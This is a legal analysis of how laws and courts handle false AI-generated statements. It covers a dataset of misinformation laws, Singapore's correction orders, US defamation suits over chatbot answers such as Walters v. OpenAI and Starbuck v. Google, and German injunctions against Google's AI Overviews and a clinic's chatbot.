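Singapore's Act and Australia's bill are in the dataset that Abbas and colleagues compiled at the National University of Singapore. It contains 409 laws, drafts and policies from 1995 to 2025. Governments adopted or proposed 11 of them in 2016 and 71 in 2025. Between 2018 and 2025, the number that apply to unintentional or careless sharers rose from 14 to 69, and the number for knowing sharers rose from 52 to 185. Platforms are a target of 219 of the 409.

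The mix of targets has changed considerably:

| Target | Share of instruments from before 2016 | Share of instruments from 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | 38% | 69% |
| People who create false content | 89% | 65% |
| People who knowingly share it | 64% | 35% |

Abbas and colleagues see a move from judging individual claims towards governing the systems that spread them. Such rules can cover AI errors as well as lies, but they mostly add to the old rules. Across the dataset, 59% of instruments allow imprisonment and only 26% allow an authority to require a correction, so Singapore's reliance on corrections is not typical.

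Lawmakers have paid less attention to chatbots than to other kinds of AI. Rules on synthetic content mostly require labels on images, audio and video, and AI-generated text is harder to identify and label. A label would do little about hallucinations, because people who ask a chatbot a question already know a machine wrote the answer.

These figures are only a rough guide to the world's laws. The researchers searched mostly in English, so they probably missed measures in countries that publish in other languages. They left out state and provincial laws, a large omission for the United States, India and Australia. The 409 entries include 45 proposals and 32 reports or commentaries, and the researchers could not verify whether another 42 entries were still in force. They also counted each substantive amendment separately, which gives more weight to countries that often revise their laws. The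 paper gives two different totals, 277 and 300, for instruments that target creators. Above all, the dataset records what laws allow, not whether they reduce harm.

### Should officials decide what is false?

In 104 of the instruments, a designated body has the power to decide whether a claim is true. The obvious objection is that officials will use it to protect themselves. Abbas and colleagues describe two measures that courts have struck down. In 2024 the Bombay High Court invalidated rules for an official fact-checking unit that would have identified false or misleading information about the Indian government, before the unit had begun work. In November 2025 Mongolia's Constitutional Court struck down a criminal provision on false information.

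India's rules strongly support the objection, because the government would have judged claims about itself. Mongolia's provision supports it less. A criminal conviction normally requires a court, so the danger there was more that people could not easily predict what would count as an offence than that officials would decide what was true. Abbas and colleagues report that the judges in both cases were concerned about broad or unclear wording and about safeguards. Two rulings are too few to establish a pattern, but no court had struck down any of the dataset's laws on platform governance by the end of 2025.

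Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld POFMA, and its reasons are the best reply to the objection. A correction is milder than removal because the speaker can leave the statement up and tell readers that she disputes the notice. Courts also make the final decision on whether the statement is false. Mothership (2021) reported that Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon found it "untenable" that a minister's opinion alone could make a statement false. By 1 July 2026, Singapore had issued 146 correction directions in 92 cases, and most required only a notice.

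The first half of this reply is sound for corrections. Readers of the prison story could see both the allegation and the denial, which they could not have done if the story had been deleted. But that argument does not justify takedown orders, and a person who refuses to publish a correction can still go to prison.

The right of review is limited. A recipient must first ask the minister who issued the order to cancel it. On appeal, the court can set the order aside only if the recipient did not communicate the statement, if the statement is true or is not a statement of fact, or if obeying is technically impossible. The Act does not let the court set an order aside on the grounds that the correction was unnecessary or that the minister ignored similar falsehoods from political allies.

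By 2024 the courts had dismissed six POFMA challenges, the appellant had withdrawn one, and only the Singapore Democratic Party had won in part, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Govt to continue studying if levers beyond Pofma are needed*. The government then issued a fresh correction direction. Challenges may rarely succeed because ministers choose clear falsehoods or because the law makes their decisions hard to overturn. The government has also repeatedly used POFMA against a few people and organisations. Abbas and colleagues cannot tell whether this reflects selective enforcement or repeated violations.

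Correcting a chatbot's answers could give officials more influence than correcting a single article. If a minister ordered a provider to attach the government's account of executions to every answer containing a disputed claim, users might see no other account beside it. This matters little for a polling date, since the official date is the correct one. But when the disputed claim is about the government's own conduct, an independent court should rule before the order takes effect, even though any falsehood would then stay uncorrected for longer.

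## Chatbot defamation in US courts

US law has no equivalent of a Singaporean correction order. If a chatbot falsely accuses a person or firm of wrongdoing, the target can sue the provider for defamation, the civil wrong of damaging a reputation with a false statement of fact. The plaintiff generally has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or took too little care over whether it was true, so courts have begun to examine the people who built the model and how they responded to complaints. As of October 2025, no US court had awarded damages over a chatbot's statement, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*.

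### Defamation and state of mind

The rules differ a little between states. In Delaware, as Judge Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, sets out, a defamation claim has five elements:

- The statement is defamatory, meaning that it tends to harm someone's reputation.
- The defendant published it to a third party.
- It refers to the plaintiff.
- A third party would understand that it is defamatory.
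- It caused injury.

Publication requires only one reader besides the plaintiff, so an answer in a private chat can qualify.

The plaintiff usually has to prove fault as well. A private person or firm must normally show at least negligence. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court let states choose the standard for private figures, as long as they did not impose liability without fault. A public figure must prove actual malice, which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Actual malice does not require ill will toward the plaintiff.

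The actual malice rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which a city official in Alabama sued over factual errors in an advertisement supporting the civil rights movement. The Supreme Court feared that people would stop criticising officials if an honest mistake could ruin them. Recklessness is hard to prove because a 1968 ruling requires that the speaker actually had serious doubts about the statement, and the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of those doubts.

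The US Constitution protects even some deliberate lies. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a Californian water board, falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, which was a crime under the Stolen Valor Act. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the Act. The leading opinion held that falsity alone does not put speech outside the First Amendment, and distinguished fraud and defamation, in which a falsehood does a particular kind of harm. Congress would therefore struggle to ban false chatbot answers in general, at least if courts treat those answers as protected speech, which is unsettled. The First Amendment is less of an obstacle to a plaintiff suing over a damaged reputation.

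A model cannot have serious doubts in the legal sense, so the plaintiff has to show that someone at the company had them. Employees make decisions when they design and release the model, before it produces the false statement, and again after someone complains about the statement. *Walters v. OpenAI* was mainly about the decision to release ChatGPT, while *Starbuck v. Google* is largely about how Google handled complaints.

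### Does Section 230 protect a chatbot?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from most lawsuits over what other people post. A court may not treat a service as the publisher of information from "another information content provider", meaning anyone else at least partly responsible for creating or developing it. If a Facebook user writes that Company X was sued for fraud, Company X can sue the user but generally not Meta.

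This protection is a poor fit for statements a chatbot generates itself, because there is no other author. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You* (2026), law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discuss why Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, relies on this reading in its lawsuit, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025). It calls Google an "information content provider" and alleges that the false statements about the company appear only on Google's platform.

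Section 230 may protect a provider better when its chatbot passes on someone else's deliberate lie than when the chatbot makes an error of its own. If a rival plants a false page about Company X and a chatbot quotes it word for word, the provider looks much like a search engine. If the model rewrites the page or merges it with others, a court could decide that the provider helped to develop the result. A user who dictates an accusation and asks only for better grammar is arguably its sole author.

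Neither *Walters* nor *Starbuck* has tested a Section 230 defense. The Georgia court decided *Walters* on other grounds, and Google did not include Section 230 among its three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the website AmmoLand.com, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington state's attorney general. He gave ChatGPT the web address of the complaint and asked for a summary. According to AEI, a think tank, ChatGPT replied that it could not access the internet or read documents. After Riehl tried the same address twice more, ChatGPT produced a summary stating that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money.

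The real complaint contained no such accusation. When Riehl asked for news reports about the case, ChatGPT gave its knowledge cutoff as September 2021, before the lawsuit began. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and had seen ChatGPT produce fabricated information before. He knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In January 2024 the court refused to dismiss the case and gave no reasons (Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*). On 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, it granted OpenAI summary judgment on three grounds. Summary judgment ends a case without a trial when no important fact is in dispute. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a blog post by law professor Eric Goldman, quotes the decision at length.

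The court held that ChatGPT's answer had no defamatory meaning because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as stating "actual facts" without checking it. ChatGPT had repeatedly shown him warnings about errors, and its training data predated the lawsuit. Riehl himself did not believe the accusation.

Walters did not show that OpenAI was at fault. He had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done to prevent errors, or that OpenAI had done less. He also counted as a public figure, because his programme drew 1.2 million listeners in each 15-minute segment, and had to prove actual malice. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce hallucinations were "industry-leading", and Walters did not challenge that evidence.

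Walters could not recover damages. He conceded that he had lost nothing, which undermined any claim to presumed damages, the kind a court can award without proof of a specific loss. He could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. Because the accusation concerned a matter of public interest, both presumed and punitive damages would also have required actual malice.

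### Knowing that a model errs

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, because the company knew the model would hallucinate. The court replied that no case makes a publisher negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". If releasing a fallible model were negligent in itself, OpenAI would be liable for every false answer, however hard it had tried to prevent errors. That would be strict liability, which *Gertz* does not allow.

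The court's reasoning is sound on the point it decided. Every newspaper editor knows that the paper will print some errors, and nobody thinks that publishing a newspaper is negligent. But editors can read an article before it appears, whereas nobody at OpenAI reads an answer before the user does. A court could reasonably expect more care in the design of a system that publishes without an editor.

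The ruling also leaves open how much care is enough, because Walters offered no evidence on the question. A better-prepared plaintiff could point out that leading models' hallucination rates vary widely on the AA-Omniscience test. But she would have to show that a more cautious design was available when the model gave the answer about her, so results from 2026 would not help much in a case about a 2023 chatbot.

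Goldman thinks the case was too weak to show much about when providers are liable. He points out that if general disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind will fail. He is also wary of measuring OpenAI against industry practice, because OpenAI largely sets that practice and smaller companies may be unable to match it. He reads the decision as implying that a company that tries to reduce hallucination cannot have acted with actual malice. That would be too lenient toward a company that had reduced errors overall but knowingly left one false accusation in place.

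### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck is an activist known for campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. He sued Google in Delaware on 22 October 2025 for $15 million. He had brought a similar case against Meta six months earlier but later dropped it, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026). His case against Google rests on 22 outputs from its AI tools, which Judge Adams lists one by one. They fall into these groups:

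| Subject | Number | Dates in 2025 | Examples of the false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual misconduct | 9 | 14 August to 9 October | At least eight women had accused him; someone had accused him of raping a minor |
| Other abuse, stalking or harassment | 4 | 14 to 19 August | His nanny had accused him of abuse and neglect; he had abused an ex-wife, who does not exist |
| The January 6 riot at the US Capitol | 4 | 15 to 27 August | He had been involved in it |
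| A criminal record | 4 | 19 August to 17 October | He had a 2001 conviction for assault; he had shot a man in the leg |
| Military service | 1 | 14 August | He had falsely claimed to have served |

Google does not contend that any of these claims is true. Starbuck alleges that its tools also invented sources for them.

He had been complaining for almost two years. In December 2023 he posted on X that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist, and he tagged the company and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day. He complained on X again in February 2024, and two days later the employee wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. On 31 July and 12 August 2025 he sent letters that reached Google's legal department, and the first of the 22 outputs came two days after the second letter.

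PPC Land reports that when Starbuck sued, a Google spokesman said the issues mostly concerned hallucinations in Bard "that we addressed in 2023". That may be true of the white supremacist claim, but all 22 outputs date from 2025.

### Why the court refused to dismiss the case

Google asked the court to dismiss the case before either side had gathered evidence. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim. Delaware's standard is especially low because success need only be possible, whereas federal courts require it to be plausible. Adams refused Google's request on 24 July 2026, but she did not find that the allegations were true. She also did not decide whether an AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for the purposes of its motion that it can.

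Google first argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the outputs. He had alleged that 2,843,917 users received false statements about him, but he got the number from Google's AI. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust a system he accused of constantly making things up. Adams replied that the system might track its users and might have reported the figure correctly, which was enough at this stage.

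It is still very weak evidence. A chatbot does not normally have access to records of other people's conversations, and a language model can easily invent a seven-digit number. Starbuck also relies on an output in which the AI "admitted" to a deliberate bias against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. If that were true, the outputs would be disinformation by Google, not errors. Adams called the theory "sensational" but let it stand until the parties could investigate how Starbuck had obtained the answer. Volokh dismissed such admissions as red herrings on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), because an AI's statements about the facts are not evidence of the facts.

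Starbuck's better evidence of publication is that two people approached him in 2025. One asked whether the assault allegations were true, and the other believed he had taken part in the Capitol riot. He has not named either person, and his lawyer conceded that they would probably have to testify.

Google also argued that Starbuck had not alleged facts showing actual malice, which the parties agreed, for now, he must prove. Adams found that the complaints, the alleged bias and the invented sources were enough. Finally, on damages, Google wanted to apply the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives and courts do not presume that a defamatory statement has caused harm. Adams held that Starbuck's claim would survive under that law too, because he had described his fear of an attack on his family, and evidence of emotional distress can be enough to show harm.

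### From notice to knowledge

The letters to Google's legal department matter most, because an employee who read proof that a sentence was false and let the model keep generating it may have acted with actual malice. Volokh thinks Google's alleged decision to keep publishing after its executives and lawyers actually knew of the falsehood could be enough to show actual malice. He adds that the people who read it after that point must have been people it could deceive, which would exclude anyone merely investigating the hallucinations.

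It is unclear how much notice Starbuck gave Google, because the court has not seen the letters and nobody outside the dispute knows which claims they identified. If Starbuck complained about a claim involving a white supremacist, Google would not know from that complaint that its model would later invent a shooting. But Google could still learn from it that the model tends to make up damaging stories about him, and letting the model continue to answer questions about him might then be reckless.

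In James Keene's case against Google, the alleged second error is closer to the first. Keene is a former FBI operative whose story became the television series "Black Bird". Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that Google's AI Overviews described him in May 2025 as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He complained that month and says Google privately apologised for an "unknown error". On 15 June 2026, an Overview allegedly described him again as having a life sentence.

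Keene must also prove actual malice. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed. Because the federal standard is higher, this is a slightly better sign for Keene than Starbuck's ruling is for Starbuck. Some of Keene's newer allegations are harder to judge. Prison records can show whether he is serving a life sentence, but may not show whether he was a "drug-dealing kingpin".

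Notifying a company of a false claim also does not prove that the right person there knew about it. When the defendant is an organisation, the plaintiff must "bring home" actual malice to the individuals responsible for the publication. At a newspaper, these are usually a reporter and an editor. At Google, a lawyer may know that a claim is false but not that the model still repeats it, while an engineer may know how the model behaves but never have seen the complaint. If neither knows enough, the plaintiff may lose even though the company's employees together had all the facts.

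Adams did not accept that Google's legal department was necessarily the wrong recipient, since managing an AI tool is a team effort and few courts have considered how the requirement applies to such tools. A strict reading would reward companies for keeping complaints away from their engineers. The Supreme Court has held since 1989 that deliberately avoiding the truth can count as actual malice, which offers some protection against this. But if Google sincerely tried to block the life sentence claim and the filter failed, it may have been careless but was probably not reckless.

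### Disclaimers as a defence

Google has also relied on its warnings that AI can make mistakes. Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the company told a federal judge in Illinois that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact. If courts accept this argument, it defeats a claim regardless of what the company knew, because a statement that nobody would take as fact cannot defame anyone.

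*Walters* gives this only limited support. The court relied on the disclaimers together with Riehl's experience of ChatGPT, ChatGPT's warning that it could not read the document, and Riehl's own disbelief. Most people who look up a builder or a job applicant have no comparable reason for doubt. Adams also noted that Delaware law, unlike the test Google drew from *Walters*, does not require proof that the reader believed the statement. She refused to consider Google's disclaimers until there was evidence of what they said and who saw them. In Keene's case, the judge treated it as a disputed fact whether there was a disclaimer at all.

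The wording and position of a warning should matter. According to Wolf River, users saw Google's note that "Generative AI is experimental" only if they clicked "Show more". In his complaint in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), Starbuck argues that users assume AI answers are accurate. Google also presents AI Overviews at the top of its search results as answers for people to use, so it can hardly argue that no reasonable person believes them. A warning attached to a doubtful sentence would be a much better defence than one attached to every answer. A German court has already rejected the argument that general warnings protect Google.

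### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River's case closely resembles the invented lawsuit against Company X. On or around 2 September 2024, Wolf River employees found that Google was falsely stating that the firm faced a lawsuit from Minnesota's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. Google's search box also suggested phrases such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit", and searches for them produced further versions of the story. One version dated the lawsuit to 2022 and another to March 2024.

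The first answer cited four sources. Two of them, a notice from the attorney general and a local news report, described real lawsuits against other solar businesses and did not mention Wolf River. The other two, a newspaper article about hidden solar fees and a customer review, did not report a state lawsuit against the firm. The AI seems to have linked a real lawsuit to the wrong company.

Wolf River says the story cost it these sales in March 2025:

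| Date | What happened | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | A customer cancelled a system of 32 solar panels, citing lawsuits found on Google | $39,680 |
| 4 March | A prospective customer declined a proposal after reading about the lawsuit online | $26,400 |
| 5 March | A customer cancelled a system of 104 panels, although the chief executive had explained that the story was false | $150,000 |
| 11 March | A non-profit organisation cancelled a solar project and a lighting project | $174,044 |

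The sales in the four dated examples add up to about $390,000, less than 2% of the $24.7 million that Wolf River told Google in March 2025 it had lost in 2024. In June it estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. The examples are good evidence that the falsehood changed what some customers did, but to recover the rest of its claim, Wolf River will have to separate the effect of Google's answers from everything else that influenced its sales.

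Volokh considers Wolf River's case considerably stronger than earlier ones, because the company appears not to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real financial losses (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*). If Wolf River is not a public figure, it can recover its proven losses by showing negligence. Its complaint also accuses Google of knowing and malicious falsehood, but it would not need to prove that to recover those losses.

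So far the courts have dealt only with where to hear the case. Google moved it to federal court in June 2025. Large companies often prefer federal courts, partly because judges there have a reputation for dismissing more cases. On 9 January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it. As of early December 2026 there was no reported ruling on whether Google had been negligent.

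### Proving a bad design or a failure to correct

A plaintiff such as Wolf River could argue that Google designed its system carelessly. The plaintiff would need to identify a precaution that was available at the time, show that a reasonable company would have taken it, and show that it would probably have prevented the false statement. For AI Overviews, one candidate is an automatic check on whether a cited page reports a lawsuit against the named firm. Searching the sources for the firm's name would be simpler, but it could miss the error if a source mentioned the firm in another context.

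The last step is a problem of probability. Suppose a precaution reduces false accusations from r₁ to r₂ per thousand answers and creates no new ones. The chance that it would have prevented any particular accusation is then

(r₁ − r₂) / r₁

If a check reduces false accusations from 20 to 8 per thousand answers, the chance that it would have prevented a particular one is 12/20, or 60%, which meets the usual civil standard of more likely than not. If it reduces them only to 12, the chance is 40%, and the plaintiff could lose even though the company failed to prevent 8 false accusations per thousand answers. Evidence about the particular error can help. The average matters much less if the source never mentions Wolf River and the check would obviously have caught that.

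A plaintiff might instead sue under product liability law, arguing that the model is defective because a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. A public figure would probably still have to prove actual malice. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court applied that requirement to a public figure who sued for emotional distress, and a court could do the same with a product liability claim over a chatbot's statement.

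A claim based on failure to correct depends less on statistics. Adams sketched one version of the facts that could prove actual malice against Google, and a plaintiff following it would try to show that:

- the notice identified the false statements that the chatbot later repeated
- it reached the people responsible for the chatbot's output
- those people knew that the statements were false
- they could have stopped them and did nothing
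- the chatbot then gave them to other users.

A private firm could win by proving less. It might only have to show that a reasonable company would have read the complaint, checked it and blocked the statement within a few days. In both kinds of case, most of the evidence is in the provider's records of complaints, tests and fixes. Starbuck can now ask for those records, which is the main practical benefit of his victory in July. Volokh has proposed a reform that would make a provider's liability depend largely on how it responds to such complaints.

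## The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

Two publishers in Munich had much the same complaint against Google as Wolf River Electric, and they obtained a court order about four months after the first false answer. On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) ordered Google to stop claiming in its AI Overviews that the publishers ran scams. Nobody had intended the falsehood, and the publishers did not have to show that anyone at Google had been careless. The order is an interim injunction, which German courts can grant quickly because applicants only have to make their case credible, for example with a sworn statement, and do not yet have to prove it in full.

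### The false overviews

The first publisher owns 12 publishing brands and runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The second is its subsidiary and publishes books and magazines on technology and history. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam". On 20 January 2026, a search for the two together produced an overview that began "Yes" and said Verlagshaus24 was known for dubious business practices. It connected the publishers with other companies and with "subscription traps", in which customers sign up for a paid subscription without realising it. A second overview, on 26 January, added that the shop billed people after phone calls that never took place.

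The publishers had no connection to those companies. The first source listed in both overviews was a law firm's article that mentioned neither publisher. As in Wolf River's case, the AI seems to have attached a real warning to the wrong company.

On 2 February the publishers' lawyer wrote to Google and also sent the letter by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the publishers to an online form. They then used the form. By their account, a search on 10 February still produced a similar overview. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

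Later overviews included an explicit warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google argued that this made an order unnecessary. The judges disagreed because the overviews varied and the old claims might return. Google had also not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they did.

### Whose statement was it?

German law distinguishes between someone who directly interferes with another person's rights and someone who only contributes to the interference. A search engine that lists other people's pages normally counts as a contributor, and has to act only after a complaint about an obvious violation. The Munich judges placed Google in the first group, for three reasons.

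Google's AI had used its own words and structure. It answered the search with a "Yes", listed the "characteristics of the alleged scam" under its own heading and advised readers what to do. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence the algorithms behind it.

The judges wrote that, "above all", the overviews contained claims that appeared in none of the sources. No linked page connected the publishers with the other companies or described them as frequently changing names.

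The judges also reasoned that the publishers would otherwise have no adequate remedy, because they could not sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, it could also ignore any falsehood that took some investigation to expose.

The argument about missing sources is the most convincing. If no one else wrote that the publishers were involved in subscription traps, Google has no other author to point to. The argument about wording is more open to dispute, because every summary uses its own words, including an accurate summary of somebody else's lie. The judges applied it that broadly, holding that even if some of the claims came from customer reviews, Google had adopted those claims by rephrasing them.

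If an AI Overview invented the lawsuit against Company X, all three arguments would apply. If it paraphrased a page that a rival had planted, only the argument about wording would clearly apply, because the claim would have a source and Company X could try to sue the rival.

### Why the older protections did not apply

Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a company that stores information for its users is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, provided it removes the content quickly once it finds out. The judges held that this hosting exemption did not protect Google, because Google had done more than store other people's text. They added that Article 6 still lets national courts order a company to end a violation. The exemption would therefore not have ruled out an injunction even if Google had qualified for it, but it could matter more in a claim for damages.

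Google also relied on two rulings by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In 2018 that court held that a search engine has to act only when it receives specific notice of a violation that is clear at first glance. The court reasoned that people need search engines to cope with the flood of data on the internet, and that a duty to check every page would threaten the existence of search engines. A search engine also usually has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists, so it cannot easily investigate their claims.

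Neither reason fits an AI Overview well. The ordinary list of links already makes the internet usable without a summary. Google can also compare its summary with the pages it cites without contacting anyone. This would have been easy here, since the first source never mentioned the publishers.

The other ruling, from 2013, concerned autocomplete. The Federal Court of Justice held that a search engine is responsible in principle for the search terms it suggests, but generally has to act only once it knows of a possible violation. The Munich judges thought an AI Overview went well beyond autocomplete because it answers a question rather than just suggesting one.

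The court considered whether Google should have to check an overview only after someone complains, but left the question open because the publishers had complained by email and through the form. It refused, however, to limit the duty to obvious violations. The law firm Grünecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), suggests that this duty to check after a complaint may matter more to search engines than the question of whose statement it was.

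### Do users know they should check?

Google's lawyers argued at the hearing that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges replied that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if further research would expose it. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers. If a false headline makes a complete statement of its own, the publisher cannot defend it by pointing to a correct article inside, because many people read only the front page.

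An AI Overview also makes sense on its own, and the judges found no warning in these overviews that the content might be unreliable. They added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The Munich court asked how a reasonable general audience would understand the overview, whereas the Georgia court in *Walters v. OpenAI* had considered how one sceptical journalist would take an answer.

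### Sorting fact from opinion

The judges went through the overviews claim by claim. German law defines a statement of fact as a claim that can be verified. An opinion cannot be true or false, and the law protects it even if it is harsh or unfounded. When a statement mixes fact and opinion inseparably, a court treats all of it as opinion if the opinion dominates.

| Claim about the publishers | Type | Why the court decided as it did | Result |
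|---|---|---|---|
| They are known for scams or dubious practices | Opinion | It rested on a false link to other companies | Banned |
| They are connected with those companies | Fact | A sworn statement denied it, and Google had no real answer | Banned |
| They lure customers into subscription traps | Opinion | Nothing in the customer reviews supported it | Banned |
| The first publisher bills people after calls that never happened | Fact | The cited article was not about this publisher | Banned |
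| They demand payment twice, change names, withhold paid digital content and cannot be reached | Fact | Google could not show that this was true | Banned |
| They work with a debt collection agency | Fact | The publishers did not show that it was false | Refused |
| They sell subscriptions and collect payments in a disreputable way | A reader's possible conclusion | Neither overview contained this claim | Refused |

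The order could therefore cover opinions as well as facts, but only because the opinions lacked a true factual basis. Someone who had read accurate reports about the publishers could still call them disreputable.

The burden of proof decided several of the claims. If a factual claim seriously damages someone's reputation, the speaker has to show that it is true. Working with a debt collector is not especially shameful for a business, so the publishers had to show that that claim was false, but their sworn statement did not mention it.

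The result of a verifiability test depends partly on who has to prove the claim. Google had produced reviews in which customers complained about unfulfilled subscriptions and poor service. The judges found that anonymous reviews were not enough to establish the facts, so they treated the claims as untrue for the purposes of the case, without finding that the customers were lying. A court can therefore ban a partly true claim if the speaker cannot prove it.

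Google's lack of intent did not help its defence and may have weakened it. When the judges weighed the publishers' reputation against Google's freedom of expression, they noted that the opinions came from an algorithm and did not express any person's convictions. They saw AI search mainly as a commercial activity and gave Google's interest in expression less weight. Under the American actual malice rule, by contrast, a provider can benefit from the fact that no person believed or doubted what its system wrote.

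### An order without fault

LG München I based the injunction partly on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which applies to anyone who causes an interference, regardless of fault. But to get damages under section 823, a victim generally has to prove that the harm was caused intentionally or negligently.

The publishers asked only for an order to stop. If Google breaches it, the court can impose a fine of up to €250,000 per breach, or detention of up to six months for its managers. Fault matters again at this stage. In a similar order against a clinic, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm threatened a fine only for a "culpable" breach. A provider that had installed a good filter and could not have foreseen its failure might therefore avoid a fine, although the order would remain in force.

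Company X could use the same rule to stop a chatbot from repeating the invented lawsuit, even if the provider had taken every reasonable precaution. To recover the cost of its lost loan, Company X would have to show that the provider was negligent. If the provider had ignored a detailed complaint, that would help to prove negligence, but only for losses after the complaint.

The Munich judges could not apply EU data protection law to two companies, so they relied on the "corporate personality right", which protects a firm's reputation. Under the AI Act, the publishers could only complain to a regulator, and the risk duties in the Digital Services Act do not cover harm to a single firm.

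An injunction covers only the claims the court has examined, and it does not bring back a customer who cancelled after reading the false answer. A firm also has to discover the falsehood and pay a lawyer before it can get one. Google had to bear 80% of the costs in this case, but a small business may still hesitate to risk the expense of suing.

### Other German courts

The case in Hamm shows that a company can also be responsible for a chatbot it did not build. Aesthetify, a German provider of cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot on its website developed by another firm. In April 2025 someone asked it whether the two doctors who ran the company were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered that they were, and in later replies gave them two specialist titles that do not exist. Neither doctor had completed specialist training. The company said it had supplied the chatbot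 with text from its website, and nobody disputed that this text contained no claim that they were specialists.

On 12 May 2026 the Hamm court ordered Aesthetify to stop making these claims. The court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own commercial conduct, according to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case. Aesthetify had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, but the judges said the company plainly had enough control over it because it had quickly changed the chatbot's behaviour after the complaint. They also rejected the argument that consumers distrust AI, reasoning, without citing a survey, that many people trust machines more than humans.

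The judges added that Aesthetify would have lost even if the law had required only reasonable care. Patients considering cosmetic treatment will obviously ask about a doctor's qualifications, so the company should have tested the chatbot on such questions before launching it. This standard is fair for a clinic's chatbot, which has a narrow subject, but it is harder to apply to Google, whose users can ask about any firm in the world. The court left open whether a company is also responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

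Two German rulings from September 2025 came before these. In Frankfurt, doctors objected to an AI Overview about penis enlargement. According to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit*, the court dismissed their application because the overview, read in full, was "ultimately not false". heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that the court thought a false overview might unlawfully obstruct competition, which would let companies use antitrust law against AI errors. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* notes that on 23 September a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication.

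A Berlin court took a different view four days after the Munich ruling, which complicates the "convergence" Vetrugno sees in the Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich decisions. A perfume company had objected to AI answers that listed cheap imitations of its products. LG Berlin II (2026) held that the search engine was not using the company's trade marks itself. The judges thought an attentive user understands that an AI summary is only a new format for search results, and that its content depends on what other people have published.

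The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. The Berlin case was about trade marks and unfair competition, not a damaged reputation, and real companies did sell the imitations that the AI listed. If an AI invents a claim, the content of the claim no longer depends on what others have published, so the Berlin court's reasoning is much weaker. The decisions do conflict when an AI accurately summarises somebody else's false page. Under the Munich court's argument about wording, the summary is the search engine's own statement, while the Berlin court would probably regard it as a search result.

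Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google had announced it would appeal against the Munich ruling. No decision on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026. Interim injunction cases cannot be appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so the publishers' dispute could reach that court only through a full lawsuit.

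The Hamm case could reach the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, sooner because the judges gave Aesthetify permission to appeal. In June, the law firm CMS listed the judgment as not yet final (*Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH*, 2026). Until the Federal Court of Justice rules on an AI-written answer, its decisions on search results and autocomplete remain the closest guidance it has given.

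### Will providers withhold true answers?

Grünecker warns that holding search engines responsible for every AI answer could encourage "overly restrictive content moderation". A provider gains little from any single answer about a small publisher, so its safest response to a complaint may be to stop generating answers about that publisher. Users would then lose accurate warnings as well as false ones.

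Aesthetify's response suggests that this concern is realistic. The company told its chatbot to answer neutrally when asked about specialists, and added a filter that suppresses the German word for "specialist". But Aesthetify had advertised that some of its doctors, including former employees, did have specialist titles. A patient who asks the chatbot about a qualified surgeon may no longer get a useful answer.

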